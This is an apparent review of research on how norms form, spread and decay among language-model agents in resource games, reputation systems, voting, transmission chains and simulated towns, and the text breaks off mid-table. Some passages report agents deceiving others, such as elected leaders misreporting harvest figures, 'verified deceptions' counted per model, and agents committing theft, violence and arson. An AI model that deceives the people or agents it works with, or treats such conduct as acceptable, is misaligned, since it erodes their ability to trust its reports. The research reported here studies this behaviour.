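Each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch depends on that effort and on the fish stock. It then consumes a fixed amount and may pay to punish another agent. For social learning, it sees how a few randomly chosen peers behaved and how well they did. Every agent then proposes a rule in a sentence or so, all of them vote, and the winning text goes into everyone's prompt for the next round. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves.

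The stock regrows more slowly than in GovSim. If *R* is the stock left after fishing and *K* the most the lake can hold, it grows by

*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*).

Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, where it equals *rK*/4. Gupta and colleagues used *r* = 0.2 for a harsh environment and 0.6 for a rich one, so the largest sustainable catch is 5% or 15% of the lake's capacity, compared with 50% in GovSim.

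To find out which part of the design mattered, they removed social learning, voting or both. They ran these tests with three models, two environments and groups that started out selfish, altruistic or mixed. Runs stopped at 50 rounds.

| What agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither social learning nor voting | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

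The last figure is inferred from the overall average of 21.0, assuming equal numbers of runs in each condition. Voting accounted for most of the effect, and adding social learning may have made outcomes worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in selfish groups imitate whoever did well recently, which in a fishery can be the agent that overfished.

The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged 32.3. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models that started with rules such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" sometimes caught too little and starved.

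Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment at round 15 in runs with simple rule-based agents, and cooperation soon declined and the stock ran down faster. With language-model agents, they only compared separate groups that had or lacked each mechanism from the start. These comparisons don't show whether a voted norm would outlast voting, because a group that loses its vote after 15 rounds has already agreed on rules during those rounds, and some of that text may remain in its prompts.

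### Reputation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 agents a system for tracking one another's reputations. The setup has no regrowing stock, but it involves the same conflict between individual and group interests. Prompts describe half the agents as self-interested and half as cooperative.

After an encounter, each agent writes a short judgement of its partner and a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether it would meet that partner again, and it can pass its opinion on to a third agent as gossip. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, based partly on the gossiper's reputation. Agents also write down how they think others see them.

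The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds in three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and an investment game in which a trustee can break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. All the agents here used GPT-4o mini.

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
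| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation had a very large effect and gossip had a small one. Gossip in the electricity game was about 90% positive, unlike much human gossip, and this may have made it less useful for spotting free riders. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups also reached 95% cooperation with the full system, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

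Several things could produce this effect. Cooperative agents drop partners with bad reputations, so defectors have fewer opportunities to exploit anyone. Self-interested agents may also behave better to protect their standing. The system also repeatedly prompts agents to judge conduct, including their own, which could encourage cooperation even if no other agent saw the scores. Hiding each score from every agent except the one that gave it would help separate these explanations.

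Ren and colleagues did not test whether cooperation would continue if they deleted the reputations partway through a run. The low rates in the bottom row come from groups that never had the reputation system and had no period of cooperation to build on.

### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight agents share a GovSim-style resource for six cycles. The remaining stock multiplies by a random factor from 1 to 3, so even a careful group can see little regrowth in a given cycle.

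In the election version, four of the eight agents are candidates. Their prompts give them attitudes ranging from altruistic (putting the group's gains above their own) to competitive (trying to do better than the others). Each candidate writes a plan for managing the resource, and the other four agents vote. The winning plan guides the group for that cycle but isn't binding, because every agent still chooses its own catch in private. Only the elected leader sees the full harvest figures, and it may misreport them.

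Across all the models and settings tested, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and harvested 55.4% more in total. In the GPT-4o runs with a prompt encouraging honesty, the choice of leader mattered a lot.

| Leadership | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 | 101 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 5.8 | 221 |
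| Elected leader | 4.5 | 179 |

"Prosocial" here means the leader weighs the group's gains along with its own. Groups did better under a permanent prosocial leader than when they held elections. Elections seem to work mainly by keeping bad leaders out, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups exaggerates the effect of elections. Agents in leaderless groups have no assigned attitude, whereas most election groups include two or three agents instructed to care about the group, and these agents take less regardless of who wins. Faulkner and colleagues did not run the same mixture of agents without an election. But the mixture can't explain the whole difference. A single prosocial leader raised survival from 1.9 cycles to 5.8, which one agent's smaller catch could not have done alone, so the other seven must also have changed their behaviour.

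When the prompt permitted deception and the candidates were mostly self-interested, electing leaders did not help GPT-4o groups, which survived 1.8 cycles, about as long as groups without leaders. In Port of Mars, an earlier simulation, less altruistic leaders were more successful at keeping their colonies alive, apparently because they were better at pressing others to contribute. The two settings differ, so a leader who does well in one could do poorly in the other.

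Every agent has the leader's plan in its prompt when it chooses a catch, so the agents may simply be following an instruction. Removing the leader after three cycles would show whether they had adopted the plan as their own rule. The main experiments did not include this test.

### Rules that agents write and the program enforces

Rehm let agents pass laws that the simulation carries out. After each harvest, agents discuss the situation and can propose a law as a short Python program. The law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between accounts or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the simulation and reports its effects to the voters. If a majority approves, the law applies in that round and every later one.

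The table shows how often groups reached the end without anyone starving. Rehm varied how much food the lake could provide, and in two of the environments its capacity shrank over time.

| Sustainable catch at the end, compared with a need of 35 | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when food was plentiful, but the evidence is not strong. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, laws made practically no difference.

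In the harshest environment, a group could survive only by building up savings or by having fewer members. Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Across all three environments, 35.4% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of proposed expulsions whose preview named a victim.

Rehm then took one law from a run and varied only the timing of the expulsion it would cause. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 54.7% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed nothing. When the expulsion was delayed, two thirds of the voters who saw the usual one-sentence summary mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had not overlooked it. Framing also had a large effect on whether agents accepted their own expulsion. Under severe scarcity, they did so 91% of the time after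 reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

These laws differ from every norm described so far because the program enforces them whether or not agents want to comply. Erasing the agents' memories would remove a naming convention but not a catch limit. A group's survival under such laws is therefore evidence that the laws work, but little evidence that the agents have formed a norm. Researchers could test for a norm by repealing a catch limit partway through a run and measuring how much the agents catch afterward. Rehm compared separate groups with and without laws but did not report such a repeal.

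### Punishing those who don't punish

If agents have to enforce a rule themselves, an agent that punishes an overfisher gives up something of its own, as in the donor game, while everyone benefits from the lake's recovery. Each agent would rather leave the punishing to another, so enforcement can fail even if they all want the rule.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm as a solution, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish violators. Suppose an agent loses 2 points when it punishes a violator, and 9 points if it doesn't and others notice and punish it. An agent that doesn't punish loses 9*q* points on average, where *q* is the chance that others notice and punish it. Punishing therefore loses fewer points on average whenever *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%.

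This raises the same problem again, because punishing agents that failed to punish also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Axelrod's model avoids this by giving each agent a single trait, vengefulness, that governs how readily it punishes both norm-breakers and agents that fail to punish them. A second trait, boldness, governs how readily it breaks the norm.

Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, recreated this game with language-model agents. The agents could discuss their strategies in ordinary language, whereas earlier studies had mostly limited agents to choosing whether to cooperate or defect. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the experiment controlled the agents' vengefulness and boldness, and metanorms formed through their dialogue.

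That is evidence that agents can arrive at a metanorm when their personalities include a readiness to punish, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted. The GovSim agents were free to criticise overfishing but almost never punished anyone, and a group that doesn't punish violators has no norm of punishment for a metanorm to enforce. Axelrod's work is also well known, so a model could have learned the idea of a metanorm from its training data.

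### When the first defection comes

Even without an outside shock, cooperation can decline during a run. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round, people typically cooperate at first and defect near the end, and they start defecting earlier as they play more matches. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for this pattern in groups of five agents running on small open-weight models. Every pair played a ten-round match, and then the whole cycle repeated. Agents could see anonymous records of earlier play but could not recognise former partners.

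Each player earned 3 points for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player 0. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting throughout earns 14. Defecting early lowers a player's total because the partner retaliates.

Jung and colleagues recorded the round in which each agent first defected against its partner. Some agents didn't follow the human pattern and instead defected early and apparently at random, or switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. The timing of the first defection is a crude measure for these agents, because a single stray defection in round 2 counts the same as a complete breakdown of cooperation starting in that round.

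The researchers also instructed two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive occasional defections and don't exploit the last rounds. In experiments with people, such players have helped keep cooperation going. In this study, the effect depended on the type of model. Among reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more often than in groups without resilient cooperators, and first defected about 0.6 rounds later. Among instruction-tuned models, they cooperated about 10 percentage points less often and first defected about 1.4 rounds earlier. It would be unwise to generalise much from these results, because the study tested only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones, and one of the reasoning models showed almost no effect.

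The reasoning Qwen3-8B wrote out before acting suggests why it defected. Let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates. Qwen calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is always more. The algebra is right for a single round, but it ignores that defecting now may lower *p* in the next round. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round might not give the best total, Qwen agents cooperated more and defected later. The same reminder had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

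A simulated decline can be an assumption built into the program. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the program itself weakens an agent's norms after ten rounds without reciprocity, so any decay that follows from this rule is not evidence of how language models behave.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

The Qwen calculation fits a wider worry that reasoning models are worse at cooperating. The best-known evidence is *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which agents played a public goods game. Players in this game contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Each player does best by contributing nothing while others contribute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some traditional models, which sustained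 high cooperation.

Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompt named the public goods game and explained its payoffs. It didn't tell agents to maximise their payoff, but a model could recognise the game from its training data. Reasoning models might therefore be working out the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing, rather than showing how they would treat a group in a less familiar situation.

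In later experiments with shared resources, by contrast, reasoning was associated with better survival. Gupta and colleagues gave agents no payoff formula, and in their rich environment the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model, often reaching the 50-round limit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. In Rehm's harshest environment, turning on extended reasoning raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Rehm notes that this conflicts with earlier reports, including Tewolde and colleagues'.

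The games reward different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Careful calculation can favour selfishness in a public goods game, where a contributor loses out unless others respond, but it can favour restraint in a fishing game, where an agent may later catch the fish it leaves. Groups can also survive without being generous. All 11 of Rehm's successful groups with extended reasoning had reduced their membership. Groups given a reserve of 100 units instead of extended reasoning succeeded at the same rate, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members to the end.

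## Transmission chains: what survives being passed on

In most of the resource games, the agents that agreed on a rule were also the ones that had to keep it. A norm that outlives its first followers must pass to newcomers who never saw it form, and each of them may change it a little. Researchers isolate this step with a transmission chain, in which each participant receives content from the previous one and passes on their own version, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design in 1932. One person's changes may be too small to notice, but they add up along the chain if most people change the content in the same direction.

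### A norm planted in a dark room

In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell adapted the chain to study a norm shared by a group. They used an illusion called the autokinetic effect, in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Nobody can check how far it moves, so people who estimate the distance aloud rely heavily on one another's answers.

MacNeil and Sherif describe Jacobs and Campbell's experiment in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Without outside influence, participants put the movement at about 4 inches. In the condition with the most social pressure, Jacobs and Campbell placed one real participant among three confederates, who gave estimates of 15 to 16 inches. At the end of each generation, one confederate left and a new participant joined. By the fourth generation no confederates remained, so newcomers could learn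 the norm only from people who had learned it in the group themselves. Other conditions used smaller groups or fewer confederates.

The exaggerated estimates outlasted the last confederate by several generations, but they declined towards the natural value in every condition. The number of confederates made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had expected that their strongest condition might create a tradition that didn't weaken at all. They proposed that each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to the natural value than the people they had learned from did, which means the norm could disappear without anyone rejecting it.

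According to *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014), Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition. On this view, even a superstition must have some inherent value to last.

### Two kinds of arbitrariness

A later experiment suggests that this conclusion was too strong. In 1971, Weick and Gilfillan asked groups of three to reach a target number by each naming a number from 0 to 10, without communicating. At least 25 procedures would work. The researchers taught some groups a complicated procedure and others an easy one, then replaced one member per generation. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had abandoned it for easier ones by the fourth generation. The easy procedures lasted all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy.

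An easy procedure was arbitrary in Lewis's sense, because another would have worked as well. MacNeil and Sherif instead call a norm arbitrary to the degree that it differs from the one newcomers would form by themselves under present conditions. The dark-room norm was arbitrary in this sense too, which is the kind that predicts decay.

MacNeil and Sherif tested this by introducing two norms at different distances from the natural one. They also thought Jacobs and Campbell's confederates had been implausibly consistent, since natural estimates spread over about 7 inches. Their own confederates therefore gave estimates ranging from 9 to 15 inches in some groups and from 15 to 21 inches in others. Groups that never had confederates averaged between 3.8 and 6.0 inches. The table shows the average estimates after the last confederate had left.

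| Generation without confederates | Norm planted around 12 inches | Norm planted around 18 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The more extreme norm decayed faster, as MacNeil and Sherif had predicted. Some of this would happen even if every newcomer closed the same fraction of the gap to the natural value, because a larger gap then shrinks by more inches. But that can't explain why, when both sets of groups averaged about 10.5 inches after the third generation, one set fell by 2.4 inches over the next generation and the other by only 0.6. Newcomers may have responded to something other than the average, such as how widely the estimates varied. The difference could also be chance, since each condition had only two groups.

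Participants in these experiments gained nothing by conforming and had little personal involvement in the task. MacNeil and Sherif point out that norms outside the laboratory, such as English spelling, can stay highly arbitrary for generations. They contrast spelling with a custom in the United States Army, where enlisted men used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Huge numbers of civilians joined during the Second World War and found the custom odd, and after a year of the war only a few old-timers still followed it.

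How much people copy also depends on whether they trust their own judgement. Caldwell and Eve asked people to build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay after seeing photographs of the two previous towers in their chain. The researchers had built the first towers to one of two designs. In some chains, builders wrongly believed that their tower would undergo structural tests before anyone measured it, which made them less sure what would succeed. The third to fifth builders in those chains, who had never seen the original towers, reproduced an average of 2.2 of the original design's four features. The average in the other chains was 1.25, no better than chance.

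### Replacing language-model agents

Researchers could repeat the dark-room design with language-model agents by planting agents that follow a fixed rule and replacing them one at a time. The population experiments with turnover differ from this design. Vallinder and Hughes replaced half their agents in each generation, but they planted no norm and selected the survivors by score.

Pilgrim and colleagues removed the effect of scores in their neutral condition, but they planted no norm, and each newcomer inherited a single prompt without seeing how other agents behaved. The population therefore resembled a set of transmission chains that branched or died out. After 25 rounds, the surviving prompts descended from an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders. This loss was drift in the narrow sense, because the program chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. However, a trait can survive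 the loss of most lineages if the remaining ones carry it.

The conformity experiment by De Marzo and colleagues resembles a transmission chain. An agent could not see its own previous answers, so each time it answered, it was in the same position as a newcomer replacing it. A planted opinion that outlasted the stubborn agents had therefore survived the equivalent of complete turnover.

The dark-room norm may have been more fragile because estimates vary continuously. A participant who hears 15 inches can say 14, and the next can say 13. An agent that must choose between two opinions can't make a small compromise, so conformity can keep the group on the same opinion. If this is right, norms about amounts, such as how much to donate, should erode more easily than norms about which of two options to choose.

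### Which content language models keep

Most chain experiments with language models pass on texts. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports an early one. According to the summary in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), the models favoured negative over positive information, as people do. They also showed human-like biases involving gender stereotypes and social, threat-related and biological information. A story's content therefore affects which parts are likely to survive, even if nobody tells the model which parts matter.

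Language models may not show human-like biases for every kind of content. Perez and colleagues also cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which language models, unlike people, showed a strong bias towards producing factual information.

Content can also change unevenly. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a preliminary study by some of the same researchers as the telephone experiment, passed a story through 50 agents. The word "magic" remained almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared within the first few generations. The story changed in bursts between stable periods, a pattern Kashima (2014) calls punctuated equilibrium in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* A few unchanged retellings are therefore weak evidence that a text has stopped changing, although a single chain can't show how common such bursts are.

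### Fifty passes with three instructions

Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 passes with six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral. They started with 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each agent received only its predecessor's text and one of three instructions: to rephrase it without changing the meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, for a total of 1,800.

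The researchers measured four properties of every text:

- toxicity, a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful;
- positivity, a score for emotional tone from −1 to 1;
- difficulty, an index based on long sentences and long words;
- length in characters.

One starting text was an angry message to a former friend that ended with a string of insults. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but calmly. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, the message became an essay on empathy and genuine connection. When the instruction was to continue the text, it became a tribute to a dead friend whose "laughter and light" would never be forgotten.

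To measure how strongly chains pulled texts towards a common state, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If the same relationship holds over each further set of 50 passes and the slope *s* is between −1 and 1, the property approaches *I*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. When *s* is between 0 and 1, the attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, the share of the property's initial distance from that position that disappears over 50 passes.

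If *I* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, the attractor is at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 ends at 0.44, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.70. Each loses 80% of its distance from the attractor, so the strength is 0.8.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The table compares their strengths. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the researchers' statistical model.

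| Stronger attraction | Weaker attraction | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

Texts lost their original character faster when the instruction gave the model more freedom. The three instructions also differed in other ways, so Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attraction, except for length.

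Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero with all the models. Other properties depended more on the model. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. Attraction was also weaker with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B than with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. When two models alternated in a chain, the attractor was often between those of the separate models, but not always, so testing each model alone is not enough to predict how a mixed chain will behave.

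A single pass could also give the wrong ranking of models for a long chain. Under the instruction to take inspiration, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine passes Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

The strength measure is limited because a slope near zero means only that the final text no longer depends on the initial one. The final texts may still differ widely from each other. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters. A fitted straight line gives only one attractor, which could lie between the clusters, where there are few texts. The toxicity result is more secure because the final scores clustered near zero.

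Models may keep negative details when they have to choose what to retain from a story, but write cheerfully when they can choose the mood of a new text. This would reconcile the rise in positivity with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that models favour negative information. Perez and colleagues found higher positivity attractors when models took inspiration from a text or continued it than when they rephrased it, and rephrasing largely preserved the original spread of positivity.

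### Where a chain of learners ends up

The theory of iterated learning explains why a chain might not preserve its starting point. In the version by Griffiths and Kalish (2007), each learner observes its predecessor's behaviour, infers a rule from it, and produces behaviour for the next learner. The learners are Bayesian, meaning that they combine the evidence with a prior, their expectation before seeing any. Under certain assumptions, the chain ends up reflecting this prior, whatever rule it started with.

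Let *p*(*h*) be the prior probability of a rule *h*, and let *p*(*d* | *h*) be the probability that someone following *h* produces the behaviour *d*. A learner who observes *d* gives each rule the probability

*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)

and picks a rule at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that, across many chains, the current learners follow each rule as often as the prior predicts. They then produce each behaviour *d* with probability *p*(*d*), and the next learners adopt rule *h* with probability

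Σ *p*(*h* | *d*) *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible behaviours. The distribution of rules has not changed, so a set of chains that reflects the prior continues to do so. Chains that start elsewhere move towards it as long as the evidence never rules out any alternative completely.

A trait that is either present or absent makes the process easier to follow. Suppose that each pass has a 2% chance of losing the trait if it is present and a 0.5% chance of restoring it if it is absent. If *x* is the share of chains that currently have the trait, the share after one more pass is

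0.98*x* + 0.005(1 − *x*) = 0.975*x* + 0.005.

The trait's prevalence settles at *x* = 0.005/0.025 = 0.2, or 20%. Each pass closes 2.5% of the remaining gap to that level, so the gap halves about every 27 passes.

| Passes | All chains start with the trait | No chain starts with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 27 | 60% | 10% |
| 50 | 43% | 14% |
| 100 | 26% | 18% |

Individual chains keep gaining and losing a trait, typically having it for 50 passes and then lacking it for 200, so a fifth of the chains have it at any time. The ratio of the gain and loss rates determines the final prevalence, and their sum determines how fast the chains approach it. If both rates were ten times lower, prevalence would still settle at 20%, but the gap between current prevalence and 20% would take about 277 passes to halve.

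Bayesian learners can produce almost exactly these rates if their prior probability for the trait is 20% and their evidence is wrong 0.4% of the time. For a learner whose evidence points to the trait, the odds in favour of the trait are 0.2 × 0.996 to 0.8 × 0.004, a probability of 98.4%. Because learners choose at random according to these probabilities, 1.6% of those with evidence for the trait still reject it. Adding the cases of wrong evidence gives a loss rate of about 2%, and the same calculation gives a restoration rate of about 0.5%.

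This result depends heavily on the assumption that learners pick at random. If they always chose the more probable alternative, they would follow the evidence in this example, so the loss and restoration rates would both be 0.4% and the trait would settle at 50% despite the prior of 20%. The theory also assumes that all learners share the same prior and understand how the evidence came about.

Perez and colleagues chose not to assume that language models have priors in the way people do, and their results suggest a reason for that caution. In the Bayesian model, less reliable transmission makes a chain reach the prior sooner but doesn't change where it ends up. In their experiment, however, changing the instruction also changed the final positivity of the texts, so a language model's "prior" would have to depend on the prompt. A prediction based on chains of rephrasing could therefore fail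 when the same model is given another instruction.

### Chains that add structure or force

Passing something on can also organise it. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned an artificial language of random words for groups of objects that differed in shape, colour and number. The language slowly became more structured as two models communicated. In one of the vocabularies, most words for a single object end in "su", those for two in "pepi" and those for three in "pitite". "Ginupepi" covers two objects of a particular shape whether they are blue, green or orange, which makes the vocabulary easier to learn but less precise.

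The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations, in which each new generation learned only part of the language. Learners have to guess the words they have not seen, which favours regular patterns over isolated words.

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, found that a chain of human participants can turn advice into a rule. The first participants read that it was unsafe for imaginary creatures called Glerks to eat purple berries, because the berries were poisonous to them. They then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next participants read one of these messages instead of the original and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. Four other scenarios used different dangers, such as tigers in caves.

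Participants increasingly wrote a bare instruction, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", without the reason. Average agreement that the action was forbidden also rose, on a scale from 1 to 6, from 3.48 among people who had read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

Partington and colleagues explain this with two weak biases: teachers prefer short messages, and learners tend to interpret a bare instruction as a rule. Once lost, the reason is also hard to recover, since a parent who has read only "Don't eat the purple berries" can't explain that they are poisonous. In the two-state example, this is like setting the restoration rate to zero. With a 2% chance of loss per pass, half the chains would have lost the reason after about 34 passes, and eventually all of them would.

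The average rating for punishment ended only slightly above the middle of the scale, and no participant punished anyone. The experiment therefore shows how people can come to believe that a rule exists, but it doesn't show a group maintaining one. Agents that condense instructions for their successors could produce the same effect, but an experiment with people can't establish that they do.

### The instruction to be accurate

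*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations, found that the copying instruction can determine the result of a telephone game. The audit reran an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which 15 agents relayed a message one after another. It ran 100 chains, all using GPT-3.5, with each of three prompts: the original, which told agents to transmit the message "as accurately as possible", one without that instruction, and one that told agents to be as inaccurate as possible.

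Meaning was lost significantly faster without the accuracy instruction. The auditors used another language model to measure how similar in meaning each message was to the original. They conclude that the original chains' high fidelity came from the prompt and was not a spontaneous social property of the agents.

The paper also reports no statistically significant difference between the chains without the instruction and those told to be inaccurate. But the *p*-value was 0.079, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't suggest that the two groups behaved alike. A larger experiment might well find a difference.

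The version without the instruction may not show how the model "naturally" transmits information, because "Relay the message" is also an instruction, and the model has to infer from it how much it may change. People would likewise assume they had more freedom when passing on a joke than when passing on a telephone number. Neither version is an obvious neutral baseline, so researchers need to say which instruction their fidelity figures apply to.

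The auditors also object that chain experiments often ask agents only to paraphrase a message, whereas people have to absorb it and recall it later. A model usually has the whole text in its prompt as it writes. Details disappear from such a chain because of how the model rewrites text, so their loss may be weak evidence about how people forget.

Whether a trait survives in a chain depends on both the model's tendencies and the instruction for passing the trait on. Vallinder and Hughes told newcomers to modify the advice they read, and Pilgrim and colleagues told the model that it could add or remove constraints when it rewrote a prompt. With the same agents and rewards, rules in those populations would probably have lasted longer if the instruction had been to copy them exactly.

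An operator can also avoid the chain by giving every newcomer the original text. One agent's changes then never reach the next, so they can't accumulate. But then the operator, not the agents, would be preserving the rule.

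## Open-ended societies: simulated towns and public agent networks

Agents in an open-ended society decide for themselves what to pass on and to whom, whereas in a transmission chain the researcher decides this. They move around, choose whom to interact with and pick from dozens of possible actions, so norms can form about things nobody planned to study. But when behaviour changes, several conditions have usually changed together, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

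### The first simulated towns

In 2023, Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a small simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a written record of its experiences and regularly summarised what it had learned from them. The researchers followed how news spread through conversation, including a party invitation, a cultural trait that had to last only until the party. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of Smallville runs as one to seven simulated days.

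*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) added steps for recognising norms in conversations and deciding whether to accept them. On the first simulated morning, an agent sensitive to smoke saw another, Carlos, smoking indoors and told him about the harm. Carlos later corrected a third agent for doing the same. Conflicts between agents surged at first, then declined as norms spread. Agents adopted norms about what one ought to do more easily than norms about what people usually do, perhaps because breaking the second kind causes less conflict. The rule against indoor smoking is closer to a social norm than the party invitation, since agents reacted to violations. But the agents were programmed to look for norms, and the models would have learned in training that people object to indoor smoking.

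Project Sid, which the company Altera published in 2024, used Minecraft. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, 30 agents received the same instruction to survive and build a village. Within 20-minute runs, they divided the work into 15 roles, such as farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the function that helped agents infer one another's goals, the roles became unstable and more alike. This partial maintenance test suggests that the division of labour depended on agents keeping track of each other. The researchers also followed the spread of a religion in the longest runs, which lasted four hours, or 12 days in the game.

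### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence World, published in May 2026, examines what agents do over weeks rather than hours. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems, ran five copies of one town, each with ten agents, for 15 days of real time. Four of the towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four.

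Every town had the same ten characters, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools, the actions an agent can ask the program to carry out. Agents could send messages, write blog posts, punch one another or set buildings on fire. They had an automatic record of events, a diary and a list of their relationships, so their behaviour could depend on what had happened days earlier.

They also needed credits to stay alive. An agent's energy fell constantly, and if it reached zero, the agent died permanently. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. To earn more, agents presented their achievements to one another. Every two days, Huxiu reports, the top three in a vote received credits. Agents could also ask for credits or steal them.

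Any agent can propose a law. It passes if 70% of all agents vote for it, with the proposer's vote counted automatically. A separate administrative program then carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution or removing an agent from the town.

Akkil and colleagues describe three channels for the rules: a constitution, notes in the prompt and the tool descriptions. The constitution's five opening articles cover amendments, participation, contributions, identity and credits, but not theft or violence. The prompt and tool descriptions prohibit both, but also give agents some encouragement to break the rules. The prompt lists punching and intimidation as ways to restore "Influence", one of an agent's four needs, and then adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool comes with the advice to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The role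 description for Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", recommends physical confrontations.

An agent may therefore throw a punch because its role calls for it, or never throw one because of the warning, and in either case the operator supplied the rule.

### How the towns fared

The table combines several measures from Akkil and colleagues. Violations are acts of violence, theft or arson, shown as a share of all actions. The rate for the mixed town is an estimate from its 237 violations and the rates for each model.

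| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Violation rate | Voting | New constitutional articles | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
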